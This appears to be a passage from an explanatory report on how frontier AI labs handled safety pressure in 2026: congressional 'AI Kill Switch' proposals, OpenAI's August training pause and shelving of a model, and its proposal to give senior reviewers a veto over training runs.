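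The labs faced outside pressure throughout the second half of the year. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Employees had some influence too. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, says more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August training pause. But pressure does not fully explain what the labs did. Anthropic had also disclosed incidents that summer, yet days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made one unnecessary.

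Competition limits how long a lab can hold back a model. A lab that delays a release by a few weeks loses some sales and perhaps its lead, while a year's delay might put it out of business. The labs held models back for between a few weeks and about two months, or replaced them with a better-behaved version. Nobody has seen what a frontier lab would do if its safety staff objected to a model that the lab could not fix quickly.

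OpenAI may be moving towards giving reviewers a veto. On the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a company should have to document its safety case before continuing any frontier training run of the kind it had paused in August. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. Safety would also count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run.

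OpenAI proposed giving each reviewer a veto over training, which would be much stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's right to make recommendations. But the company's leaders still have the final say on release. Every reviewer on the list works for OpenAI, and the chief executive could replace one who refused too often.
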